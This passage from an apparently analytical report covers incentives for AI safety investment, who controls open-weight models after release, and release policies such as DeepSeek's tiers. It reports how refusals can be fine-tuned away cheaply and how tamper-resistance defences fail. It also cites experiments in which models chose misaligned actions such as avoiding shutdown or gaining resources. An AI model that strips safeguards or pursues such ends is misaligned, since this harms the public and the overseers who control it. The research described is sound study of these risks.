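Now suppose the regulator requires the downstream firm's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below its existing level of 0.5, and requires nothing of the developer. The developer can then supply no safety and leave the downstream firm to supply all of it. The developer's revenue falls slightly to 0.245, but it has no costs, so it is better off. The downstream firm keeps only 0.0049, just enough to make it worth staying in business, and final safety falls to 0.49.

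Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring. The loss of 0.01 is tiny, but under the same formulas any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires, and near the bottom of that range safety falls by almost a quarter. With a floor below 0.375, the developer earns more by contributing as before. The paper proves that for every split that gives both players a share of the revenue, some floor will backfire.

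However, the developer withdraws completely only if the revenue split is fixed. In the paper's own proof, the players know about the 0.49 floor when they bargain and choose the split that maximises their joint profit. The developer gets 351/400 of the revenue, or about 88%, and supplies 0.245, nearly as much as without regulation. The downstream firm's profit falls to zero. Final safety is again 0.49, so the regulation still backfires, but the developer gains mostly by taking the firm's revenue.

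Safety floors for both players can work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the final product must reach 1, each player contributes 0.5 and keeps 0.25. Safety is then double what it was without regulation, and both players keep more. Both can gain because, without floors, each pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half of the revenue from it, and so invests too little.

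The players could not do this by agreement alone, because once the developer has supplied 0.5, the downstream firm would do better to add only 0.25. The firm would then keep 0.3125 instead of 0.25, and the developer would be left with 0.125, less than if there had been no agreement. The developer can foresee this, so it won't supply 0.5. Floors for both players make the agreement credible, which may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation. The general proof covers only small increases above the unregulated levels, and a regulator who set the floors too high could drive one of the players out.

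The table summarises these cases with an equal split, along with a fourth case in which modification is cheaper.

| Case | Developer supplies | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.49 downstream only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Floors of 0.5 upstream and 1 downstream | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
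| No regulation, cheaper modification | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.5625 | 0.375 |

Laufer and colleagues also simulated nearly 50,000 games in which the players could invest in performance as well as safety. Weak floors aimed mainly at the downstream firm backfired again. In further simulations with a floor only on the downstream firm, the developer put all its money into performance and left safety to the firm.

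### What cheaper modification does in this game

Laufer and colleagues don't examine the fourth case in the table, which is calculated here from their formulas. Suppose better tools cut the downstream firm's cost coefficient, c₁, from 1 to 0.25. The firm now adds 0.5/(2 × 0.25) = 1 to safety. The developer's best choice does not depend on c₁, so it still supplies 0.25, and final safety rises from 0.5 to 1.25. The developer's profit triples because it receives half the revenue from the firm's safety work. The proportional loss from a backfiring floor also shrinks. A floor now backfires only if it is between 1.125 and 1.25, so it can reduce safety by at most 10%.

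If the players could renegotiate to maximise their joint profit, the result would be less favourable to the developer, whose share of the revenue would fall to a fifth. Its contribution would fall to 0.1, but final safety would rise to 1.7 because more of the work would move to the player who can do it more cheaply.

This optimistic result depends on the assumption that downstream firms only add safety and earn money by doing so. The game leaves out people who spend a few hundred dollars removing a model's refusals, and companies that sell "uncensored" models and earn more as safety falls. Cheap tools help these groups as much as they help developers who are careful about safety. The game also treats all safety work as interchangeable, although a downstream firm can't easily make up for some upstream choices, such as what to include in the pretraining data.

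The game's revenue share also fits open-weight models poorly. A developer who releases a model under a permissive licence gets no share of what downstream firms earn, so δ is zero and the formula δr/2c₀ gives zero safety investment. Yet real developers do some safety work. Alibaba releases Qwen2.5-7B under Apache 2.0, and the model refused most harmful requests in the *SafeSteer* tests, so developers must have reasons to invest in safety that the game leaves out.

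### Upstream work that replaces downstream work

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies one provider that sells access to a model to several competing firms. They might be travel agencies that use the model as a chatbot. It saves them money, but sometimes it gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, which damages the agency's reputation or leads to a fine. More safety data makes such accidents rarer. A firm's cost per unit of output is

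a + b/(k + (n + 1)^ρ)^β

where n is the number of safety examples that the provider collects and k is the number that the firm collects for itself. The constant a covers costs that no amount of safety data can remove, b sets the cost of imperfect training, and β determines how quickly more data reduces that cost. The bottom of the fraction contains the effective amount of safety data:

k + (n + 1)^ρ

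The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general examples apply to the firm's particular task. If ρ is one half, 9,999 examples from the provider are worth 100 of the firm's own.

Each firm wants a certain effective amount of safety data and collects only what the provider has not supplied. If an agency wants the equivalent of 200 examples and the provider's data is worth 100, the agency collects the other 100. If the provider improves its data until it is worth 120, the agency collects only 80, and its chatbot is no safer than before. Final safety rises only when the provider supplies more than the firms would have wanted.

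This replacement can still be worthwhile, because the provider does the work once for everyone. Suppose 300 agencies each want an effective amount of 200, ρ is one half, and an example costs the same whoever collects it. The cheapest way to reach 200 is for the provider to collect about 22,500 examples, worth 150 to each agency, and for each agency to collect 50 of its own, for a total of about 37,500.

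But the provider pays for its own examples and recovers the money only through access fees, which it negotiates with each agency separately after it has invested. If a fixed subscription gives the provider half of each agency's gain, its best choice is to collect only about 5,600 examples, worth 75 of an agency's own. Each agency must then collect another 125, and the total number collected rises to about 43,100. The agencies would all be better off if they paid the provider to collect more, but no single agency has a reason to pay for a benefit that the other 299 will share.

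In this example, underinvestment wastes money without making the chatbots less safe. Tsoy says only that the provider *may* underinvest, because competition pushes investment up. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. That makes the provider's work more valuable to them.

Tsoy finds that a safety floor does not backfire. A floor below the level firms would have reached anyway changes nothing, and a higher one never reduces the provider's investment, though a very strict one might make firms give up the model. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their game's simpler costs and its lack of downstream competition and detailed bargaining. The formulas also suggest a more specific explanation. In the earlier game, the downstream firm normally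 adds the same amount whatever the developer does, but a floor forces it to fill any gap, so the developer can do less. Tsoy's firms fill the gap with or without a floor, and they pay lower fees if the provider leaves them more to do.

The model can also show when copying would remove the incentive to invest. Tsoy considers a potential competitor who could enter the market with equally good safety data. The firms can use this threat to bargain for lower fees, but the competitor would have to charge enough to pay for its data, so the original provider can still charge something for its own. Tsoy doesn't consider a competitor who copies the safety work for nothing. If we set the competitor's data cost to zero in the same formula, fees fall to the bare cost of running the AI model, and the original provider recovers none of its safety spending. This requires a copy that is as good as the original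 in every other way, and customers who can switch freely. An open-weight alternative without the extra safety work lowers fees by the same amount whatever the provider invests, so the provider's best choice stays the same as long as it remains profitable.

None of this covers catastrophic risks, which Tsoy explicitly excludes. Tsoy's model deals with frequent, fairly small errors that become predictably rarer as developers collect more data, and it assumes that the firm responsible pays for them. An AI model that helped someone make a biological weapon could do far more damage than any firm could pay for, and developers would have no steady stream of accidents to learn from. The market incentives that lead travel agencies to improve their chatbots may therefore be too weak to prevent a disaster.

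### Why developers publish safety work anyway

Two of the largest closed-model companies give away detailed descriptions of how they want their models to behave. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that explains the values and conduct it wants from its Claude models. It released the document under CC0, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose without asking. OpenAI has published its equivalent, the Model Spec, since 2024, and put the 2025 version into the public domain under the same licence so that others could adapt and build on it.

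Anthropic uses its constitution at several stages of training. Claude itself uses it to write practice conversations, produce answers that fit the described values and rank possible responses. *Open Character Training* describes a way to do much the same with any written constitution, so a rival could use this published method to train its own model with Anthropic's text.

Anthropic says it publishes such documents for accountability, so that outsiders can tell which of Claude's behaviours it intended and which are mistakes, and can give better feedback. It also hopes that a community of outside critics will form around them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives similar reasons and reports that public feedback has led to many changes since the first version, so openness has some value to the company itself. OpenAI also uses the Model Spec to give its research, product,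 legal and other staff a shared vocabulary, and that benefit doesn't shrink when a competitor reads the document.

But neither company has given away the most expensive part of its work. OpenAI calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and leaves out details such as the exact training recipe for a behaviour. It has released tests for compliance with the document, which should spare copiers some of the expense of checking. Anthropic says it aims to release more materials useful for training and evaluation. Until developers share their training data or methods on a similar scale, these publications are weak evidence that they will share costly safety work with competitors. The study of public science also suggests that the publications may have little effect on other companies, since the companies it covered responded to usable inventions but hardly at all to abstract knowledge.

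Reputation is another reason to publish, because customers and governments may trust a company more if they can inspect its safety work. But it can also lead companies to wait. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post, suggests that some laboratories may hold back important results until the public cares more about safety and publication would do more for their image. They may also withhold research that could improve a competitor's capabilities. Blomquist and colleagues see the same tension, since some safety measures also advance capabilities or depend on them.

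A developer can also benefit from common standards. If other companies adopt its way of describing good behaviour, independent testers will build tools that fit its models, and customers who know its rules will find its products easier to use. OpenAI makes this possible by letting others adapt its Model Spec, though it does not claim a commercial benefit from doing so. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but evidence on how well these work in the long term is limited.

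Whether a firm benefits from its rivals' accidents depends on how serious the accidents are. In Tsoy's model, a firm gains when a rival has more accidents, because the rival's costs go up. That seems right for a travel agency whose chatbot gives bad advice. But an accident serious enough to turn customers or governments against AI in general would hurt every developer, giving each a selfish reason to make its rivals safer. The largest companies have the most to lose and might pay for protection that everyone can use, even if nobody else contributes. Blomquist and colleagues describe a similar possibility for powerful states, which may gain enough from a public good to provide it alone. This reasoning favours sharing defences against the worst misuse more than sharing what makes one company's assistant more pleasant or reliable than another's.

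### Has copying reduced safety spending?

A good test would track developers' safety budgets as their models became easier to copy, and compare them with the budgets of similar developers whose models did not. The work by Laufer and colleagues and by Tsoy is theoretical and contains no data on what developers spend. The 2021 study by Arora and colleagues has data and makes the concern plausible, but it is about corporate science in general.

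Meta's history provides some indirect evidence, since releasing its models' weights evidently didn't stop it from investing in them. Interconnects estimates that Meta's spending on post-training rose from $10–20 million for Llama 2 to more than $50 million for Llama 3.1, although Meta released the weights of both. Meta also gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training for its public release. We don't know how much of the $50 million went to safety, though, or whether Meta would have spent more if nobody could copy the results. Meta's newest licence also requires companies above a revenue threshold to get a separate agreement, so Meta may hope to recover some of the cost from the largest users.

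Even a clear fall in a developer's safety budget would not show that copying was the cause. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism, and cites 2016 work by Armstrong and colleagues on how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be careful. A company in such a race has reason to neglect safety even if no one can copy its work. Cheaper methods could also reduce a budget without reducing safety, since a developer that once needed a large dataset might now get similar refusals from 100 examples.

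Free-riding also requires that developers want the safety work they could copy. Kimi K2.5 refuses fewer dangerous requests than closed models of similar capability. Cost is unlikely to be the reason, so its developer may have chosen not to add more refusals. Making other companies' safety work even cheaper to copy would probably not change that choice.

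## Who controls an open-weight model's behaviour after release

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can add refusals that its developer left out or remove those the developer put in. Whoever changes the model last still has only partial control over its behaviour, because pretraining has already shaped it, often in ways the modifier knows little about, and someone else may run it for the public.

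### Six actors and their powers

The table shows what each actor can do once the weights are public. A hosting company runs models on its own servers for customers, and a repository, such as Hugging Face, distributes the files.

| Actor | Can change | Can see | Can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream developer | Later versions and their licences | Download counts and public reports | Nothing in existing copies |
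| Downstream modifier | All the weights in its own copy | The weights, but seldom the training data | Its own changes and part of the earlier training |
| Hosting company | Filters, standing instructions, choice of model | Customers' requests and the answers | Its own service, for all customers at once |
| Repository | Which files it lists, and on what terms | Uploads, downloads and model descriptions | A listing, but not the copies people have made |
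| User | The request, or everything on their own machine | The answers | Their choice of model and settings |
| State | Laws, funding and public purchasing | What companies report and its own testers find | Lawful use within its borders |

Without the training data, people who download a model can't rule out that it will plant weaknesses in the code it writes. Willison reports this worry about Chinese models in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*. A licence can also reserve more control than a developer can exercise. Lambert notes that the terms for Google's older Gemma models allow Google to restrict use remotely, which would be hard to do to a copy on an offline computer. Rules that require products to display a phrase such as "Built with Llama" have largely not taken hold.

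A hosting company can change a model's answers without altering its weights. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project study of Chinese models by Colville, Yang and colleagues, compared two versions of Kimi K2 Thinking on the same questions. The downloadable version, without internet access, kept close to the Chinese government's positions on Xinjiang, religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy. The version on Moonshot's international website, which could search the web, gave more balanced answers to some questions. On others, it began to answer from foreign sources, then stopped and displayed a refusal. Moonshot had also trained the hosted version further, so web search may not explain the whole difference.

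A repository can stop distributing a file, which is a cruder power than a host has. Casper and colleagues report that platforms like Hugging Face struggle to identify models that break their rules, because there are so many models and they differ so much.

Users can change a model's behaviour a lot with instructions alone. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026), Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, tested a community version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. Four sentences of standing instructions raised its score to between 0.93 and 0.97, on a scale from −1 (Beijing's position) to +1 (the Taiwanese government's position). On a hosted service, however, the company usually writes the standing instructions, and the user may never see them.

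States can influence a model before its release. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and companies can comply through training as well as filters. Other states mostly learn about a model by testing it. Estonia's foreign intelligence service tested DeepSeek and found that it concealed key information about Estonia's security, according to CEPA, a policy institute. A state's speech laws may also affect people outside its borders. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, ran tests from Australia on ten commercial models. Fortune (2026) reported that the American models sometimes behaved as though limits on political speech in countries such as China and Thailand applied to users elsewhere.

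### How far control moves downstream

Much of the evidence suggests that cheap transfer gives control to the people who modify a model. They can remove its refusals for a few hundred dollars, and the developer's corrections reach only those who install them. They can also add their own values. The Malaysian company Zetrix built NurAI, an assistant that follows Islamic law, on DeepSeek's V3. When Colville and colleagues asked it how a gay or transgender user could protect their rights, it recommended gradual repentance. A university in the United Arab Emirates built K2-Think on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Its English answers gave the facts about abuses in Emirati-run prisons in Yemen, but its Arabic answers called the same information unreliable. Alibaba had no obvious reason to train this difference into Qwen, so it probably came from the later training or from Arabic source texts.

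People who modify a model can also remove positions it inherited. In 2024, Willison described tests by Leonard Lin in which some community versions of Qwen 2 showed little of the original's censorship.

Colville and colleagues found traces of Chinese government messaging in models from all ten companies they tested, including companies outside China that had built on Chinese models. NurAI gave a balanced answer when they asked it in English about the history of Taiwan "as its own country", but when they misspelled "its" as "it's", it answered that Taiwan had been an inalienable part of China since ancient times. The later training had apparently covered the expected wording of the question but left the older behaviour in place. The study was qualitative, and the researchers generally asked each model a question three times, so a single odd answer could be chance.

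Ko compared the community version of Qwen with the original more systematically, using 22 pairs of opposing statements in English and in both Chinese scripts. The community version no longer refused questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and its answers moved somewhat towards Taiwan's position. In English and both scripts, however, it still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. Its makers had left in place a political position that is harder to notice than a refusal, because it shows only when someone asks the right question.

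Distillation can also pass on such positions. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which the censorship-like behaviour of DeepSeek's R1 appeared in models distilled from it. A company's model might therefore acquire some of R1's political positions along with its reasoning ability, even if the company started from an American base model.

### What pretraining leaves behind

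*Alignment Pretraining* provides the best experimental evidence that the base model matters. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text. They varied only the text about AI. One model was trained on the ordinary text, another on a version with most discussion of AI filtered out, and two more on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories. The synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for one of these two models, and badly for the other.

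Each model then had to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios, where the misaligned action would help an AI system do things such as avoid shutdown or gain resources. The scenarios formed two groups, one drawn mainly from articles and one drawn from textbooks. The synthetic documents covered only the situations in the first group.

| What the base model read about AI | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
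|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. It also worked on the textbook scenarios, so the model had not just memorised the right answers.

All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model trained on the good examples 9%. The gap had narrowed from 36 points to 25. But the safety data in post-training dealt mainly with dangerous requests and toxic language, while the test scenarios dealt with deception and the pursuit of power.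 Post-training aimed at deception and the pursuit of power might have narrowed the gap further.

After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI did better, not worse, than the ordinary one, possibly because it represented more clearly the behaviour that post-training was discouraging. It is also uncertain how well fairly small models' choices between two written options predict what a large model does when it acts on its own.

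Modifiers share this power with upstream developers. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of the base model's training gave most of the benefit, so a modifier could continue training an existing base model in the same way. That requires far more text and computing than an adapter does, but much less than pretraining a new model.

### Safeguards meant to last

An upstream developer who expects hostile modification can try to make a safeguard hard to remove. One of the main methods, which Casper and colleagues reviewed in 2026, is to filter the pretraining data so that the model never learns about a dangerous subject. This seems to give fairly durable protection when it removes a whole scientific or engineering domain, but not when it targets tendencies, such as toxicity, or narrow scientific topics. A few examples are probably enough to bring back a tendency, whereas someone who wants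 to restore missing expertise has to find the material and train the model on it.

Even the better results for filtering have exceptions. One team found filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. In another study, a model that could not answer questions about biological threats unaided could do so when researchers put the relevant scientific text in the prompt. Filters also remove harmless documents, and it is unclear how they could handle skills that both attackers and defenders use, as in computer security.

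The other main method is tamper resistance, training a model so that later harmful fine-tuning has less effect. Developers of these defences often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred training steps, and many fail within dozens. Longer-lasting defences tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues add that even thousands of steps might take an attacker minutes and cost tens of dollars.

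*Alignment Pretraining* found that a tendency from pretraining lasted through post-training. This is compatible with these findings because that post-training was meant to make the models safer, and a tendency is much more likely to last through such training than through a deliberate attempt to remove it. Good pretraining may therefore affect how models behave after careful or indifferent people modify them, but do little to stop a hostile modifier.

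Few developers say whether they use these methods. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025. The documentation for six families mentioned choosing training data for safety, none mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI reported testing what hostile fine-tuning could do to its model. Developers may have taken precautions they didn't document, but governments and people who modify the models can't rely on those.

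### SEA-LION, a national model on borrowed foundations

Singapore's SEA-LION models show what a well-funded modifier can and can't change. AI Singapore, a national research programme, makes them for Southeast Asian languages. They are part of a S$70 million government programme, according to *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* (Tan, 2025).

AI Singapore has kept the freedom to change suppliers for its SEA-LION models. GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* lists versions built on four open foundation models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. In late 2025 AI Singapore released one version based on Qwen3 and another based on Gemma 3, the latter with help from Google Cloud, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*. Alibaba, which developed Qwen3, was still involved in adapting it. TechNode (2025) reported that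 the company gave technical support, that the model was trained on another 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, and that AI Singapore contributed regional data and handled the evaluation.

Colville and colleagues found that the Qwen3 version of SEA-LION reproduced Chinese propaganda in some languages but not in others. Regional training may have only partly replaced the answers inherited from Qwen3. But Qwen3's own answers also varied by language. They defended China's actions in Xinjiang when the question was in English and cited criticism from human rights groups when it was in Thai or Hindi, so SEA-LION may have inherited the inconsistency. Only a side-by-side test of the two models in every language could distinguish these explanations.

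AI Singapore's description of a later version, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* (May 2026), says the model "has not been aligned for safety" and tells developers to do their own safety training. AI Singapore made the model by distilling a larger Qwen model into a smaller one and then merging models, so any refusals probably come from Alibaba's training of Qwen. A company that uses the model could add a separate filter such as *SEA-Guard* (2026), which recognises harmful content in eight Southeast Asian languages, but not Khmer or Lao.

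In September 2026 AI Singapore moved to an American supplier for a new version of SEA-LION. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) reports that it used Nvidia's Nemotron models as the base, as the teacher for distillation and as finished models to merge with its own. Continued pretraining of the 30-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens took 114 hours on 32 H200 GPUs, or about 3,700 GPU-hours. At the $3 an hour assumed earlier, that would cost about $11,000. A national programme can therefore easily afford late changes to a base model's training.

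The larger model, with 120 billion parameters, improved overall in all seven languages that AI Singapore tested. Its safety scores were less consistent.

| Language | Nemotron 3 Super | SEA-LION v4.8 (120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 0.0 | 65.6 |
| Malay | 21.4 | 34.7 |
| Burmese | 0.0 | 10.2 |
| Thai | 30.4 | 32.3 |
| Vietnamese | 47.4 | 47.5 |
| Filipino | 45.2 | 41.9 |
| Indonesian | 55.2 | 49.3 |

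The scores come from *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tests whether a model can tell safe text from unsafe text, including text that is offensive only in a particular culture. A model could do well on it and still help with a dangerous request. The Tamil score probably rose because the model understands the language better, since its score for understanding Tamil also rose, from 18 to 80. The falls are harder to explain, because the continued pretraining included no dedicated Filipino text, but Indonesian was among the most heavily weighted languages.

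AI Singapore also kept Nvidia's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, because replacing it would have meant changing other parts of the trained model. Nvidia's tokenizer splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did, which AI Singapore says may limit what further training in those languages can achieve. The original developer's choice of tokenizer had no political or safety aim, but those who modify the model can reverse it only with difficulty.

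Switching to an American base doesn't guarantee that a model will be free of Beijing's positions. Ko asked Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, a later relative of SEA-LION's base, whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. The probability of "yes" was 0.91 in the simplified characters used in mainland China, 0.06 in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, and 0.03 in English. Nvidia's documentation lists training data generated with Chinese models, which may explain the result, but ordinary web text could have had the same effect. Ko found that web pages about Taiwan in simplified characters used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as those in traditional characters.

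Local control can introduce its own slant. Context reported that an early SEA-LION model's answer about Suharto, Indonesia's former authoritarian president, focused on his achievements, while answers from Llama 2 and GPT-4 mentioned his human rights record. Singapore's media regulator, IMDA, later had people from nine countries try to provoke cultural bias in a Gemma-based SEA-LION model, which the government funds, and in three foreign models. Singapore Law Watch reports that more than half of the 5,313 answers showed bias, with more of it in regional languages than in English. Because the participants were looking for bias, ordinary users would presumably see it less often.

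### Responsibility and records of ancestry

Suppose a clinic's chatbot runs on a SEA-LION model and gives a patient dangerous advice in Tamil. Nvidia trained the base model and the teacher model, AI Singapore did the regional training and merging, another company may have compressed the result, a host wrote the standing instructions, and the clinic offered it to patients. The fault could lie with any of them or in the combination of their work. Even compression can alter behaviour, and Colville and colleagues cite research in which storing models' weights at lower precision restored censorship that the models had lost. The clinic may not know which base model it is using, because permissive licences often let a company sell a product without naming the model it is built on.

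A record of a model's ancestry would at least show whom to ask, and which descendants to test after someone finds a fault in a base model. Most such records are statements by whoever modified the model. AI Singapore's description of its May 2026 model names the Qwen base and the Qwen teacher and mentions merging, but doesn't name the other models. A model's outputs about its own origins are even weaker evidence. Colville and colleagues got a response from a Japanese model, made by the company Abeja, that named Alibaba Cloud as its developer. The model's base was indeed Alibaba's Qwen2.5, but a model can also learn to produce such a statement from another model's outputs.

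Researchers can check some claims about a model's origins from its weights. Fine-tuning usually leaves most weights close to their old values, so statistical tests can show whether two models were trained independently. Casper and colleagues say that one such comparison takes little compute, but that mapping all of Hugging Face would take millions of them. Current methods also handle merged models poorly and can't measure how much each parent contributed. Distillation is a particular problem because the student's weights need not resemble the teacher's. If a Llama model is trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, a test of its weights might correctly link it to Llama but miss DeepSeek's influence on its behaviour.

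Developers could watermark their models in advance by adding a hidden pattern to the weights or outputs that identifies the model, but fine-tuning, merging or compression can make current watermarks undetectable. Cryptographic proof of training could in principle show that a developer left certain data out or followed a particular safety procedure, without revealing the rest of the data. For models with billions of parameters, such proofs still require too much computation to be practical, and many safety procedures are hard to express in a form that a proof can cover.

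Models with the same ancestry can behave differently. Ko's two Qwen models have the same parent, which a complete record would correctly list, yet one refused questions about Tiananmen that the other answered.

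## Release policies for open-weight models

A developer with a finished model can keep it on its own servers, publish the weights, or host the model for a while and publish later. A developer that keeps its model closed can still release the weights later, but it can't recall them once they are published. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem.

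This can make waiting worthwhile even when immediate release looks good on average. Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing a model brings benefits worth 10 if it is safe and harm worth 100 if it has a dangerous fault, which has a 5% chance. Publishing today is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. Hosting the model for three months first might reduce the benefit to 8, but if tests in that time are sure to reveal any dangerous fault, waiting is worth 0.95 × 8 = 7.6. If the tests catch only half of dangerous faults, waiting is still worth 5.1. If they catch fewer than about 38%, publishing at once is better.

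### Testing what a model can become

Developers can reasonably test a hosted model with its filters and monitoring in place, because that is how users will encounter it. People who download the weights can leave out the filters and, for a few hundred dollars, remove the refusals. Tse and colleagues therefore say developers should measure the most dangerous abilities that a capable attacker could get out of the weights. Ordinary prompting gives only a lower limit on those abilities. They consider testing under hostile fine-tuning necessary before open release.

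Few people have the skills for such an attack, but this offers little protection, because a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and upload the result for people who know nothing about fine-tuning to run. The largest models are a partial exception, because running or retraining them takes expensive hardware. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that the larger a model is, the more its dangerous abilities increase when its safeguards are removed.

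OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report trying to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which an attacker breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of capability in both fields. The retrained model may have been slightly better at biology than existing open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

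OpenAI knows its own models better than most attackers do, so the test may have overestimated what others could achieve at the time. But attackers can keep using the same weights for years, with better training methods and tools than OpenAI had in 2025.

### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with existing models because a dangerous ability matters less if people can already get it elsewhere. The risk that a release adds to what is already possible is its marginal risk. If R(E) is the risk from the existing set of models and tools, E, the marginal risk of a new model M is

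R(E ∪ {M}) − R(E)

The estimated added risk of releasing an open model depends on which existing models it is compared with. A closed model may be equally good at finding software flaws, but its provider can control how it is used, so an open model that only matches it can add risk. A weaker open model without such controls may be a better baseline. Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with such baselines.

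A greater weakness is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Once M is public, it is part of E, so a second model with the same abilities adds almost no risk. Suppose the yearly chance of some attack is 1%, and developers accept any release that raises the chance by no more than a tenth of its current value. After eight such releases the chance can more than double, to 2.1%, even though every developer followed the rule and no release added more than 0.2 percentage points.

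Judging releases by marginal risk also gives developers an excuse to publish. If two companies have equally dangerous models, each can argue that its own release adds little risk because the other will soon publish anyway. Because this argument may be true, a limit on marginal risk needs to be paired with a limit on total risk. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend and, if necessary, change the threshold for release.

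### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its internal policy for deciding when it may publish a model's weights, based on comparisons with other models. The policy covers four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*).

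DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the leading models available only through a controlled interface. It compares them separately in each risk area and ignores overall rankings, because a model that is mediocre overall might be exceptionally good at hacking. The table is based on 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

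| Tier | Position in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, a test without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
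| L3 | Level with or above the closed frontier | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

A red line is an outcome that DeepSeek considers unacceptable, and the safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk remaining after safeguards. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analyses. Outsiders may therefore learn that a margin exists but be unable to judge whether it is large enough.

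DeepSeek approves hosting and downloading separately because its server-side filters, or guardrails, don't come with the weights (刘, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 2026). A model could therefore be available on DeepSeek's website and API while its weights stay private. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), any model that DeepSeek might release for download must be tested without these guardrails.

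DeepSeek's test is weaker than OpenAI's. According to press accounts, DeepSeek switches off the filters but leaves the model's own refusals in place, so the results may not apply to a version fine-tuned to remove them. 刘 reports that DeepSeek also distinguishes a model that can deceive from one that also tends to. This distinction is useful for a hosted model, but someone who modifies a released model may be able to change its tendencies cheaply, so a decision about publishing weights should depend mainly on what the model is able to do.

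The tiers also have the moving baseline built in. If DeepSeek has a model that is slightly better at hacking than any open model, it is in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If a less careful company then publishes a better one, DeepSeek's model falls into L1 without having changed. 程 provides some protection against this by requiring DeepSeek to record severity, likelihood, uncertainty, marginal contribution and cumulative contribution for each type of harm, and by ruling out any release whose remaining risk is unacceptable. But a model in L1 doesn't automatically get a red-line analysis, even if the best open model is already close to the line.

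The upper boundary also depends on how fast closed laboratories advance. If they slow down, Chinese models could reach L3 sooner, and DeepSeek's strictest rule would apply to more of them. 刘 reports that Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model from November to January for safety reasons. If closed laboratories speed up, a model with the same dangerous abilities is more likely to stay in L2.

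DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. The company also separates the teams that evaluate models from those that release them, but it still makes the final decision about its own products. 刘 doubts whether such voluntary commitments will hold when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

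### The test that came before the policy

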